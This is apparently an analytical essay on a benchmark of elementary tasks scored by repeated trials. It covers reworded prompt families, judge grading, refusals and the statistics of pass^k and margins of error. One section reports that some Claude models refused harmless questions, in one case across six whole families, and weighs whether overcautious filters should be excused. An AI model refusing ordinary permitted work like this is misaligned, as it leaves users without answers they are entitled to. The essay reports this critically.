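An extra step may matter more to a model than to a person. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of logic questions, each with a base question and four reworded versions. With its reasoning turned off, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the base questions right, but it got all five versions right in only 60.3% of the families. It got both the base question and a passive-voice version right 98.7% of the time. That figure fell to 72.4% when the rewording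 replaced a statement such as "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with its logical equivalent, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining", which takes more work to follow. With reasoning set to high, the figure rose to 94.5%, so a rule like the one in variant 3 may cause little trouble for models that reason at length.

How much a variant differs from the original probably matters too. *ReTRE* (2026) found that models that accept both images and text generally performed worse on mathematics and science tasks as the variants became less similar to the original.

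The colored-letters family also seems to test more than one skill. Kelly and colleagues classify it as color identification, but a model that identifies every color correctly will still fail if it picks the wrong letters. This family may not be typical of the other 135, but they chose it as their example, and by their own definition I would not call its four prompts one task at one difficulty.

### Where the failures fall within a family

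Seeds and variants are about equally difficult for models on average. For each of the top 12 models, the chance of getting a prompt right four times out of four differs between seeds and variants by at most 4.5 percentage points. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, has a 95.6% chance on seeds and a 93.2% chance on variants. The seed is the most-failed prompt in about a quarter of the families with failures, as expected if all four prompts in a family were equally likely to be the worst.

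These averages do not show that the prompts within each family are equally hard. If every family contained one very hard prompt, and the seed was as likely as any variant to be the hard one, seeds and variants would have the same average even though the prompts in each family differed greatly in difficulty.

If a model failed because it lacked a skill, it should tend to fail several prompts in the same family. Kelly and colleagues measure this with an intraclass correlation, which is 0 if results within a family are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 if a model always passes or fails all four prompts in a family. For the top 12 models, it is between 0.09 and 0.20.

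That correlation is weak, but it still raises the chance of repeated failures within a family. If a model fails 6% of prompts, and each prompt is treated as simply passed or failed, then after failing one prompt it has a 14% chance of failing a second in the same family with a correlation of 0.09, and a 25% chance with a correlation of 0.20. Those chances are two to four times the overall 6% rate, though the model will still usually pass.

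Gemini 4 Carbon's main score shows the same pattern. The model got every version right in 80.5% of families. That score would be about 77.4% if its failures were independent, and 93.8% if it always passed or failed whole families. The actual score is about a fifth of the way from the lower figure to the higher one.

Question selection may have lowered the correlation. Kelly and colleagues removed tasks that the whole panel always solved and tasks that people often got wrong, so the remaining families are probably more similar in difficulty. When families differ less in difficulty, one prompt's result is less useful for predicting the results of the others in its family.

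Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong trial have mistakes on only one prompt, and the model gets the other three right on all six trials. Rare failures would produce much the same pattern by chance, so it isn't strong evidence that one particular prompt in each family causes the mistakes. For example, if a model had a 10% chance of making at least one mistake on each prompt, independently, 85% of its imperfect families would have mistakes on only one.

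Comparing models gives better evidence, because chance would not make them all stumble on the same prompt. At least two of the 18 models make mistakes in 122 families, and in 83 of those a single prompt accounts for at least half of all the wrong trials. In families where three or more models make mistakes, the most-failed prompt receives 61% of the wrong trials on average. If each model's failures fell on a random prompt in the family, it would receive 43%. (This is more than 25% because the most-failed prompt is, by definition, the one with the most failures.)

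In the most extreme published case, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant, the spatial reasoning question mentioned earlier. The four prompts in its family are not equally difficult for models, even if the writers meant them to be.

### Inconsistent models or uneven questions

Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of capability. Their main evidence is that the top 12 models solve between 99.3% and 100% of families at least once. But a family counts as solved after only one right answer in 16 trials, on any of the four prompts. A model that always solves the easiest version and never solves the hardest would therefore count as capable but inconsistent, when it may be unable to do the harder version. *FormInv* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier tests that reword questions, which measure how much a model's results change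 without first establishing whether it can solve the problem.

Some prompts may instead be harder than the rest of their family, or faulty. The concentration of failures across models and the kinds of mistakes the models make both support this explanation. In 16% of failures, the error involved something partly hidden or overlapping, such as keys bunched on a ring, and these cases were concentrated in 53 prompts. Changing the layout of a picture can easily hide part of an object, which makes the picture harder to read even though the skill and the logic stay the same.

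Faulty prompts probably explain much less. The 15-of-18 variant passed a manual check for consistent logic and a clear answer. When Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed wrong answers from all the models, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct or defensible. However, 3% of 5,552 wrong answers is about 170, and the 15-of-18 variant accounts for only 78 wrong trials, so the flagged answers could include those from a few faulty prompts that nearly every model failed.

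Both explanations are probably partly right. If models shared no difficult prompts, the most-failed prompt would account for 43% of the wrong trials, and if they always failed on the same one, it would account for 100%. The actual figure is 61%, about a third of the way from 43% to 100%, so differences in difficulty between the prompts explain some of the failures, but many still vary from model to model. The Alice riddle shows that a model can fail one version and solve another when the only difference is a pair of small numbers.

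Differences in difficulty between a family's prompts have a large effect on the main score, because the family's score can't be higher than the score on its hardest prompt. A model that always fails one of the four prompts gets zero for the family, however well it does on the other three.

Whether that is fair depends on how people would do. If they found the 15-of-18 variant as easy as the rest of its family, it would be a blind spot that many models share, although "inconsistent" would be an odd word for models that fail it on nearly every try. If people struggled with it too, the variant would not belong in the family. Researchers could help settle this by testing the variants on people, starting with those that several models fail repeatedly rather than all 408. They could also add control questions like those in the Alice study. For the colored letters, they could ask a model to list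 the second consonants without naming their colors, and then to name the colors of letters that someone had already picked out.

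## How the repeated trials are run and graded

A program sends each exam prompt to a model six times and passes the answers to a second model, which marks each one right or wrong. Kelly and colleagues collected 58,752 answers this way from the 18 ranked models. They also tested 11 older models and repeated many of the runs with less reasoning, for a total of 52 runs and 169,728 answers.

### What a trial includes and leaves out

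In each trial, the model receives one prompt, with the uncropped image if there is one, and replies once. It gets no worked examples and no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer usually puts before a user's message). It can't search the web or run code.

Kelly and colleagues left out tools so that the results would reflect the model and not the software around it. This probably lowers scores, because a model that could run code could use it to sort a list, count letters or enlarge the crowded part of a picture. The people who tried the seeds had no tools either, but many developers would give a model tools for this kind of work. Chat apps add their own instructions and often tools, so a model may do better or worse in an app than its exam score suggests.

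Each trial ends after one reply, so nobody can ask the model to look at the mugs again, and the model can't usefully ask a question. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result. That is often helpful in a conversation, but in the exam a question in place of an answer is a failure. This can't have lowered the models' scores much, since they declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of wrong trials.

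The First Exam's biggest omission is agent work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a job over many steps. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) describes ShellBench, a test of 100 everyday jobs such as reconciling expenses and booking venues, which launched on the same day as the First Exam. GPT-6 Astra came first on ShellBench but completed only 62.5% of the tasks, while it got 96.8% of its single trials right on the First Exam. A gap is expected, because the ShellBench jobs are much longer and involve messy files and sometimes planted malicious instructions, but it makes a First Exam score a poor guide to how well a model will do as an agent. Kelly and colleagues want to extend their method to such tasks.

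### Sampling settings and reasoning effort

Kelly and colleagues had to use the default sampling settings for many of the models. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p (a setting that restricts the random draw to the most likely tokens) from requests whenever a GPT-6 model is reasoning. Anthropic rejects any request to Claude Opus 5, one of the older models in the exam, that changes either setting. According to Google's documentation page *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores custom values. Schmalbach, a software developer, reports in a blog post that the next generations of Google's models will reject them.

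For at least six of the 18 ranked models, the default temperature is the only one customers can use. This makes it hard to call the defaults unfair, even if one company's sampling is narrower than another's. It also means that outsiders can't run the models at equal temperatures to find out how much of a model's consistency comes from narrow sampling.

For reasoning effort, however, Kelly and colleagues departed from the defaults. They ranked each model at the highest level they tested, which was "max" for Anthropic's models, "xhigh" for OpenAI's, and "high" or "xhigh" for Google's. The default is medium for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and high for Claude Opus 5. The main ranking therefore shows models at or near their most thorough, and many customers will be using less effort.

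Levels with the same name aren't equivalent across providers. At "xhigh", GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 204 reasoning tokens per answer and Gemini 4 Hydrogen used 13,775, although providers count these tokens differently. OpenAI also offers a "max" level for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, which is higher than the level used in the exam. Anthropic's models ran at their top level. This may not always suit such easy questions, since Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 can overthink simple tasks at max effort.

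### How the judge model marks an answer

The judge model is Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model that was also part of the calibration panel. Software first removes the tested model's internal reasoning and any control tokens, leaving the visible response. The judge then receives the question, the response and a reference, which is either a correct answer or a rubric (a list of conditions that the response must meet). It must reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether the tested model's final answer is equivalent to the reference.

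Kelly and colleagues published the judge's instructions, which contain four rules about equivalence. The examples here are invented:

| Rule | Reference | Response that should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets around a multiple-choice letter don't matter | C | (C) |
| Numbers may be in digits or words | 12 | Twelve |
| Lengths of time may be in different units | 2 days | 48 hours |
| A response to a rubric must meet every condition | Exactly five words, none containing "e" | "A big dog ran fast" |

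Suppose a model answers the mug question with "There are seven mugs at the front, and four of them have no steam." The reference answer is 4. The judge has to identify "four", not "seven", as the final answer and apply the rule about numbers written as words, so it should reply "Yes". If the model instead correctly describes four mugs without steam but concludes that there are five, the judge should reply "No", because only the final answer counts.

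The rules don't settle every case. One of the colored-letters prompts requires a list separated by semicolons. A model that names the right colors but separates them with commas hasn't followed the instruction, but its answer is arguably equivalent to the reference. If the model writes "navy" where the reference has "blue", the judge must decide for itself whether that is close enough.

The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got only 83.6% of its own trials right when it took the exam. This matters little for grading short answers, because comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than answering the question. Rubrics are more of a concern, because they can require the judge to do the kind of elementary task that the exam tests. For example, it must count words to check that a response has exactly ten, which a short program would do without error.

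Kelly and colleagues ran the judge at temperature 0 to make its marking repeatable, though results can still differ because of the rounding problem described earlier. However, Google strongly recommends the default temperature of 1.0 in its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. It gives similar advice for all Gemini 3.x models, including the judge, in *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*. Matching "four" with "4" is simple, so the effect is probably small.

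### Mistakes in the marking

A single marking error can lower the main score much more than average accuracy, because the main score gives a family full credit only if every answer is right. Suppose a model gets all 24 trials in a family right, but the judge wrongly fails one of them. The family's score drops from 100% to 33%, which lowers the model's main score by about half a percentage point, while its average accuracy falls by only 0.03 points.

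To estimate how often the judge was too strict, Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2's review of the wrong answers. For each of the 1,492 combinations of a model and a prompt with at least one wrong answer, Fable read one wrong answer along with the question, the reference and any image. Based on its labels, 3% of the trials graded wrong, or about 0.3% of all trials, may have been correct. Both figures assume that a model's other wrong answers to the same prompt were wrong for the same reason. The researchers spot-checked Fable's labels, but no human annotators validated them.

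The effect of a 0.3% error rate in grading depends on where the errors fall. If they were spread randomly across trials, a perfect model would have a main score of only about 95%, since each family needs 16 correct marks. If the judge instead always failed the same one or two prompts and made no other mistakes, a perfect model would lose only one or two of its 136 families and score about 99%. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because an ambiguous question or a doubtful reference answer would affect every trial of a prompt.

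Such errors matter most for the best models, which make few real mistakes. If the flagged answers were spread evenly over the 18 models, each would have about nine. That would be about 13% of the 73 answers that GPT-6.2 Astra got wrong, but less than 1% of those that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got wrong. Kelly and colleagues don't report the actual distribution, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have had none.

The audit covered only answers that the judge had failed, not the 52,929 that it passed, so there is no estimate of how often it was too lenient. If the judge passed one wrong answer in 20, about 290 wrong answers would have counted as right, more than the 170 or so that it may have failed unfairly. Having people grade a random sample of a few hundred passed answers would give a rough idea of the rate.

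This gap also makes it hard to rule out favoritism. The judge is a Google model that grades both Google's models and their competitors, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one model family for grading "could introduce subtle same-provider bias". Any bias is probably small, because most answers are short and objective, the judge's instructions don't name the model that wrote the response, and OpenAI's models took the top two places. But evidence of any leniency toward Gemini would be among the answers that the judge passed.

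Even a small bias could change close results. GPT-6.2 Sol, in second place, is 1.1 points ahead of Gemini 4 Neon. Three wrong marks, each in a family where the model otherwise got everything right, would be enough to reverse their order. The margins of error on these scores are more than 5 points, so the order is uncertain anyway. A simple check would be to have models from OpenAI and Anthropic mark all the answers again, and have people settle any disagreements.

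### Refusals and other missing answers

The models failed 5,823 trials in total, and 95% of those failures were wrong answers. The other 271 trials produced no answer to grade but still count as failures. Based on the published rates, these were 148 refusals, 118 responses that reached the output limit, and five errors in the testing setup.

A refusal here means that the provider's safety system blocked the response. Only Anthropic's models refused, and they also accounted for 99 of the 118 cut-off answers, so they gain most if these failures are forgiven:

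| Model | Trials refused | Trials cut off | Main score | Main score with missing answers counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.64% | 0.12% | 73.7% | 76.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.28% | 0.61% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.62% | 0.06% | 63.0% | 67.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.87% | 0.21% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.12% | 2.02% | 41.6% | 45.6% |

No Google model gains more than 0.7 points, and OpenAI's scores barely change. The ranking hardly changes either. Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each move up one place, and Opus 5.5 stays 12th.

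Opus 5.5 refused 53 times, all in six families. Those families are worth 4.4 points of the main score, exactly what the model gains when its refusals count as correct. So it must have scored almost nothing on these families because of the refusals, while getting nearly all of its other answers in them right. The questions are harmless, and Kelly and colleagues don't explain what set off the safety system.

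Humanity's First Exam counts refusals as failures, arguing that models should not refuse "benign, basic tasks". This makes sense from a user's point of view, since someone who needs mugs counted doesn't get a count, whatever the reason. Excusing refusals would also reward a company for an overcautious filter, because a model that refused every difficult question could get a perfect score.

On the other hand, a refusal arguably does less harm than a wrong answer, because a refusal is obvious, while a model that miscounts the mugs gives no sign that anything is wrong. Anthropic labels refusals so that software can detect them. For Claude Opus 5, it also offers a beta feature that automatically sends a refused request to another model, so a developer who uses it may still get the right answer. A refusal also reveals little about whether the model can count, which the question was meant to test.

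Counting refusals as failures seems right for a score meant to show how often a model completes an easy task. But a refusal and a misleading answer lower the score equally, and the difference between them may matter more than a 4-point difference in score to someone choosing a model to work unsupervised. Kelly and colleagues partly make up for this by publishing the refusal rates separately.

Testers are partly responsible for cut-off answers because they set the output limit. On Claude Opus 5, this limit covers both reasoning and the visible answer, and Anthropic recommends allowing at least 64,000 tokens at the highest effort levels. Kelly and colleagues don't state the limits they used. Haiku 5.5 averaged 13,351 reasoning tokens per answer and hit its limit at least once in 20 of the 136 families. A higher limit might have prevented some of these cut-offs, but a model that needs tens of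 thousands of tokens to answer an elementary question is not very practical.

The five errors in the testing setup are the hardest to justify counting against a model, because they may have nothing to do with the model and the testers could have rerun those trials. Three of the errors occurred in trials of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and counting those trials as correct would raise its main score from 18.6% to 19.1%.

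## How six answers per question become one score

A model answers every prompt six times. Kelly and colleagues use these answers to estimate the chance that four tries at the prompt would all be correct. They multiply the estimates for the four prompts in each family, then average the products over the 136 families to get the exam's main score. Two models with the same average accuracy can end up more than 40 points apart on this score.

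### Right at least once and right every time

If a model has a probability *p* of answering a prompt correctly on each trial, the chance that at least one of *k* trials is correct is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which researchers call pass@k. The chance that all *k* are correct is *p*^*k*, which they call pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"). For a single trial, both equal the model's accuracy, but the gap between them widens quickly as *k* grows. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 99.99% chance of being right at least once in four trials and a 66% chance of being right all four times.

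Chen, Tworek and colleagues popularized pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), crediting the idea to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. They used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. Ignoring the failed attempts makes sense here because a programmer can run automatic tests to find one that works. They also found that higher temperatures were better for larger *k*, since more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

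A customer-service agent can't keep retrying a refund until it gets it right, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an AI agent completes the same task in all k trials. It tested agents that handle shop orders and airline bookings for simulated customers. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single trial, but its chance of completing a task in all eight trials, averaged over the tasks, was below 25%.

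That drop is steep, but it would have been much steeper if all the tasks had been equally hard for GPT-4o, since 0.61^8 is only about 2%. GPT-4o must have completed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Testers therefore can't calculate pass^k from a model's average accuracy. They have to repeat each task several times and see which ones the model gets right consistently.

Tests of agents now often report both measures. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step work with software tools, Kimi K3 completed 87.6% of the tasks at least once in three trials but only 58.8% in all three. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) criticizes τ-bench for applying pass^k only to repeated runs of a task and never altering the task. The First Exam's family score partly addresses this limitation by combining repeats with variants.

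### Estimating four tries from six

Nobody knows the true value of *p* for a prompt. The testers see only six answers, of which some number *c* are correct. To estimate pass^4 from them, Kelly and colleagues use the formula that Yao and colleagues proposed:

pass^4 = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. There are 15 ways to choose four answers from six. If five of the six answers are correct, five of those 15 sets contain only correct answers, so the estimate is 5/15, or one third. If four are correct, only one set does, so the estimate is 1/15. If three or fewer are correct, no set does, so the estimate is zero.

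The matching formula for pass@4 is 1 − C(6 − *c*, 4) / C(6, 4), which counts the sets that are not entirely wrong. The last column of the table shows a simpler estimate of pass^4 that the exam does not use:

| Correct answers out of six | Average accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 | Simpler estimate, (*c*/6)^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% | 48% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% | 20% |
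| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that gets three of six answers right scores 100% on pass@4 and 0% on pass^4. It gets the full pass@4 score because only three answers are wrong, so any set of four must include a correct one.

The simpler estimate raises the observed accuracy to the fourth power, but its results are too high on average. It works as if the testers drew one of the six answers, put it back and drew again, so the same correct answer can count several times toward a run of four. The exam's formula never uses an answer twice in the same run.

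Suppose the model's true chance of a correct answer is 90%, so the true pass^4 is 65.6%. Over many batches of six trials, the exam's formula would average exactly that figure, while the simpler formula would average 72.3%. The error grows when the scores for a family of four such prompts are multiplied together. The true figure is then 18.5%, while the simpler formula would average 27.3%.

The simpler estimate also depends on how many trials the testers run. With four trials on each prompt instead of six, it would average 75.1% for the same model, so a model could appear to get worse just because testers ran more trials. Chen and colleagues found the opposite bias in pass@k, where the shortcut gives results that are too low and tend to rise as testers add trials. They proved that their formula, which the exam uses for pass@4, has no such bias.

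However, an estimate can be right on average and still be far off for a particular prompt. In the example above, the true figure is 65.6%, but the exam's formula can only give 100%, 33%, 7% or 0%, and it gives 100% a little over half the time. Running six trials instead of four helps, because four trials could only give 100% or 0%. For a family of four prompts like this one, the two extra trials cut the variance of the estimate by about half.

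### From four prompts to a family

To score a family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the pass^4 estimates of its four prompts. The result, which they call family pass^4, estimates the chance that all 16 trials would be correct if the model answered each prompt four times. This is the every-time score, the exam's main measure of reliability. Some examples:

| Correct answers out of six on each prompt | Average accuracy | Every-time score |
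|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 6, 6, 6, 5 | 95.8% | 33.3% |
| 6, 6, 5, 5 | 91.7% | 11.1% |
| 6, 6, 6, 4 | 91.7% | 6.7% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 83.3% | 1.2% |
| 6, 6, 6, 0 | 75.0% | 0% |

The family with results 6, 6, 6 and 5 scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/3, so the model loses two thirds of the credit for one wrong answer out of 24. If it makes one mistake on each of the four prompts, it scores (1/3)⁴, or 1/81.

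The model's overall score is the plain average of its 136 family scores, so each family is worth about 0.74 percentage points. An overall score of 75% could mean that the model scores 100% on three quarters of the families and 0% on the rest, or that it has a 75% chance of answering any given family without a mistake.

Where a model's errors occur can matter more than how many it makes. For example, two models could answer the same four families and each get 92 of the 96 trials right, an accuracy of 95.8%. Model A makes one mistake in each family, so it scores 33.3% on all four and 33.3% overall. Model B makes all four of its mistakes on a single prompt, so it scores zero on that family and 100% on the other three, which averages to 75%.

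So at equal accuracy, a model gets a higher every-time score if its errors are concentrated in a few families. Once a family's score has fallen to zero, further mistakes there can't lower it, while the first mistake in a family with none cuts that family's score by two thirds. Within a single family, however, the score is slightly higher when the mistakes are spread across prompts. As the table shows, two mistakes on different prompts leave 11.1%, and two on the same prompt leave 6.7%. This makes little difference overall. If Model B had spread its four mistakes across all four prompts of its bad family, its average would have been 75.3% instead of 75%.

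Models with the same accuracy can get very different every-time scores, depending on how their mistakes are spread across families. GPT-6.2 Astra got 73 of its 3,264 trials wrong. If each mistake had been in a different family, its every-time score would have been 64.2%. If the mistakes had been in as few families as possible, it would have been 97.3%. The actual score was 92.4%, near the top of that range, because the mistakes were concentrated on a small number of prompts.

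Kelly and colleagues also define a less strict measure, family pass^1, which is the chance of getting all four prompts right with one try at each. Comparing it with the every-time score helps separate the effect of repeating questions from the effect of varying them. If the model gets one of its six answers wrong on every prompt in a family, family pass^1 is 48% and the every-time score is 1.2%, so most of the loss comes from repetition. If the model always fails one prompt, both scores are zero because it never gets all four right.

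### The Family Reliability Gap

The Family Reliability Gap is meant to show how often a model can solve a family but doesn't do so reliably. It equals family pass@4 minus the every-time score. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of 16 trials, four on each of four prompts, is correct. It equals 1 minus the chance that all 16 trials fail, which is the product of the four prompts' values of (1 − pass@4).

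Family pass@4 is a very low bar for saying a model can solve a family. Three correct answers out of 24 are enough for a score of 100%, as long as they are all on the same prompt. If the prompts were multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guessed at random would have a 99% chance of getting at least one of its 16 tries right.

The model in the earlier example can't do one version of a task. If it always solves three prompts in every family and always fails the fourth, its family pass@4 is 100% and its every-time score is 0%, so its Family Reliability Gap is 100 points, the largest possible. Kelly and colleagues also measure the Single-Prompt Reliability Gap, which subtracts pass^4 from pass@4 for each prompt. Because this model gets the same result each time it's given the same prompt, its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 75% and the gap is zero.

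In practice, the family gap also adds very little information. Family pass@4 is between 98.5% and 100% for all 18 ranked models, so the gap is almost exactly 100 minus the every-time score. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 100 − 92.4 = 7.6 points.

A stricter upper term would be more useful, such as the chance that a model solves each of the four prompts at least once in four tries, which is the product of the four pass@4 figures. The gap for a family with results 6, 6, 6 and 0 would then be zero, because the model never solved the last version. The gap for 5, 5, 5 and 5 would be 98.8 points, because the model solved every version but could not reliably solve them all. Anyone with the trial results could calculate this without running the models again.

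*SEATauBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in Southeast Asian languages, measures robustness with a ratio instead of a difference. It divides the chance of success on all three trials of a task by average accuracy. For example, a model with a 50% chance of solving each task on each trial has a robustness of 12.5% / 50%, or 25%. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same accuracy but a robustness of 100%. The ratio separates consistency from ability more cleanly than the family gap does, but it is misleading on its own, since a model that reliably solved one task in 100 and no others would also get 100%.

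### The margin of error

GPT-6.2 Astra's score is 92.4%, give or take 4.3 points. The 4.3 comes from the bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result would change if the exam had contained a different set of families.

To calculate the confidence interval, a computer draws 136 families at random from the exam's 136, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some families come up more than once, and about 37% don't come up at all. The computer averages the model's scores on the families it drew, then repeats the process many times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages. The published margin is half the width of that range, but the interval need not be symmetrical around the score. On the math and algorithmic families, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% with an interval from 95.0% to 100%, which extends 3.3 points down but only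 1.7 points up.

The computer draws whole families because a model's results within a family are correlated. Drawing the 544 prompts separately would ignore this correlation and make the margins on average accuracy too narrow. With a correlation of 0.20 within families, the highest among the top 12 models, the correct margin is about a quarter wider.

The margin on the every-time score is wide mainly because 136 families is a small sample and most family scores are close to 0% or 100%. If every family were scored pass or fail, a score of 92.4% would have a margin of about 4.5 points, close to the published 4.3. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of families, so reducing it to 1 point would take roughly 2,500 families. Running more trials on the existing prompts would hardly narrow the margin for GPT-6.2 Astra, which gets nearly all of those prompts either always right or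 always wrong.

Margins of this size make it hard to tell which of two closely ranked models is better. The runner-up, GPT-6.2 Sol, is 5.5 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. If the two models' margins were independent, the margin on that difference would be about 6.7 points, so the lead could be luck. But they probably aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions and models tend to fail on the same prompts. Redrawing the families as before and calculating the difference between the two models each time would be a better comparison. It would probably give a narrower margin and might show which model is better.

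The bootstrap also fails when a model has the same score on every family, because redrawing identical scores always gives the same average. Many models have a family pass@4 of 100% on all 136 families, so the bootstrap would give them a margin of error of zero. Kelly and colleagues therefore use a Wilson interval for family pass@4. This formula for pass-or-fail data leaves some uncertainty even when every result is a pass, and here it gives a range from 97.3% to 100%.

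Humanity's First Exam does not do the same at the other end of the scale. It lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at low effort with an every-time score of 0.0% and a margin of 0.0 points, as if the model were certain to fail any family. A Wilson interval would extend up to about 2.7%.

These margins show how much a score might change with another 136 families, written and selected the same way, and new trials. They don't cover faulty questions or mistakes by the judge model.

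### What six trials cannot establish

A prompt gets a perfect score when all six answers are correct, but that is weak evidence that the model always gets it right. A model with a 39% failure rate on the prompt would still get six out of six about 5% of the time. So by the usual 95% standard, a perfect score is compatible with any failure rate up to 39%.

A perfect family is stronger evidence, but an unreliable model can still produce one by chance. Suppose a model has a 12% chance of failing any given trial, whichever of the four prompts is used. It will get all 24 trials right about 5% of the time, and the exam will then record a score of 100% for that family, even though the model's true chance of getting 16 out of 16 is only 13%.

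Six wrong answers are just as inconclusive. A model that solves a prompt 20% of the time has a 26% chance of failing all six trials, which counts as a persistent failure even though the model sometimes gets the answer right. A model that fails a prompt 10% of the time has a 53% chance of passing all six. The split between persistent and intermittent failures is therefore only approximate, especially for any one prompt.

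These errors matter much less for the overall score, because the formula is unbiased and errors tend to cancel out over 136 families. If every prompt in the exam had a true success rate of 90%, the score for a single family would typically be off by about 27 points, and the average of all 136 by only 2.3. A developer can therefore trust a model's overall score much more than its score on the one family that resembles their own use.

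Measuring individual prompts well takes many more trials. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo at least 40 times on each of their shop tasks to get reliable success rates for each one. Forty successes in 40 trials would rule out failure rates above about 7%. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, a model would need 299 successes in a row. Testing all 544 prompts this way would take 162,656 answers from one model, nearly as many as Kelly and colleagues collected in all 52 of their runs.

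Six trials also don't directly measure how a model would do over a longer run. The formula for pass^k needs at least *k* trials, so one can't calculate an eight-trial figure like τ-bench's from the exam's data without further assumptions. A model that fails a prompt 1% of the time has a 94% chance of getting it right six times in a row, but only a 37% chance of getting it right 100 times in a row.

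## Why success every time is scored instead of average accuracy

GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of its trials right, but its main score is 92.4% because one wrong answer takes away most of the credit for a family. Kelly and colleagues argue for scoring this strictly on the grounds that people expect a model never to fail an elementary task, that average accuracy hides differences between the best models, and that small errors add up in automated work. These arguments are most convincing for jobs that run many times without supervision, but they are a weaker reason to rank models this way, because average accuracy puts the 18 models in almost the same order.

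### Whether people could meet the standard

Kelly and colleagues say that elementary tasks "require reliable execution on every call", but they offer no evidence about what users expect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, a category that covered made-up facts, other inaccuracies and the work of checking for them. People clearly mind mistakes, but the study doesn't show that they expect AI to make none.

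People would not meet the standard themselves, since the exam's human solvers got 90.8% of the final seeds right with one try each. Their score under the every-time rule would depend on why they make mistakes. Someone who miscounts through carelessness may get the next try right, but someone who has misunderstood the question will probably fail again.

The estimates below are not in the paper. They assume that the variants are as easy for people as the seeds.

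| Assumption about people's mistakes | Human every-time score | Where people would rank |
|---|---|---|
| Every try has an independent 90.8% chance of being right | 21% | Between GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the bottom two models |
| People always solve the 86 families whose seed all four solvers got right, and get the other 50 right three times in four | 64% | Between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, in 11th and 12th place |
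| Each person either always or never solves a given family | 91% | Between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the top two models |

The first figure is 0.908^16. In the second case, a family with a 75% success rate has a 1% chance of answering correctly 16 times in a row, so nearly all of the score comes from the 86 families. In the third case, repetition makes no difference, so the every-time score equals average accuracy.

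The mistakes in the human test fit more than one of these cases. Missing a capital letter looks like a slip, while naming a real treaty for an event that never happened looks like a false belief that would lead the person to repeat the mistake.

The estimates are also somewhat optimistic, since the rough calculation described earlier gave new solvers a success rate of about 85%. People's every-time score would be about 25% if each seed's success rate in that calculation applies independently to every try, and about 85% if each person always or never solves a family.

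People sometimes get questions like these wrong. The nine people who took SimpleBench, another test meant to be easy for non-specialists, averaged 83.7%, according to *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*.

Measuring an every-time score for people directly would be difficult, because they remember questions they have just answered. A more practical test would give each person the four prompts of a family once each and compare the result with the models' chance of getting all four right in one try. If people had an independent 90.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly, they would get all four right in 68% of families.

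Kelly and colleagues reply to doubts about the human test by recalculating the results for the 86 families whose seed all four people solved. In those families, the Family Reliability Gap ranges from 7.0 to 80.6 points across the models, almost the same as the 7.6 to 80.1 points on the whole exam. This is good evidence that the gap does not come from questions that people find hard, but it doesn't show that people would be right 16 times out of 16. By the same rough calculation, new solvers would get about 89% of those seeds right.

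A better defense is that software can be held to a stricter standard than people. Buyers expect a calculator to make fewer mistakes than someone working by hand. A model may also give the same wrong answer to thousands of customers, far more than a careless clerk would affect. This defense makes sense, but it changes the reason for the strict rule. The rule would then be justified for tasks that people hand over without checking the result, which include some difficult tasks and exclude some easy ones.

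### What a steeper score adds

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on average accuracy and by 29.4 points on the every-time score. Much of the larger gap comes from the formula for the every-time score, though Kelly and colleagues present it as a difference that average accuracy doesn't show.

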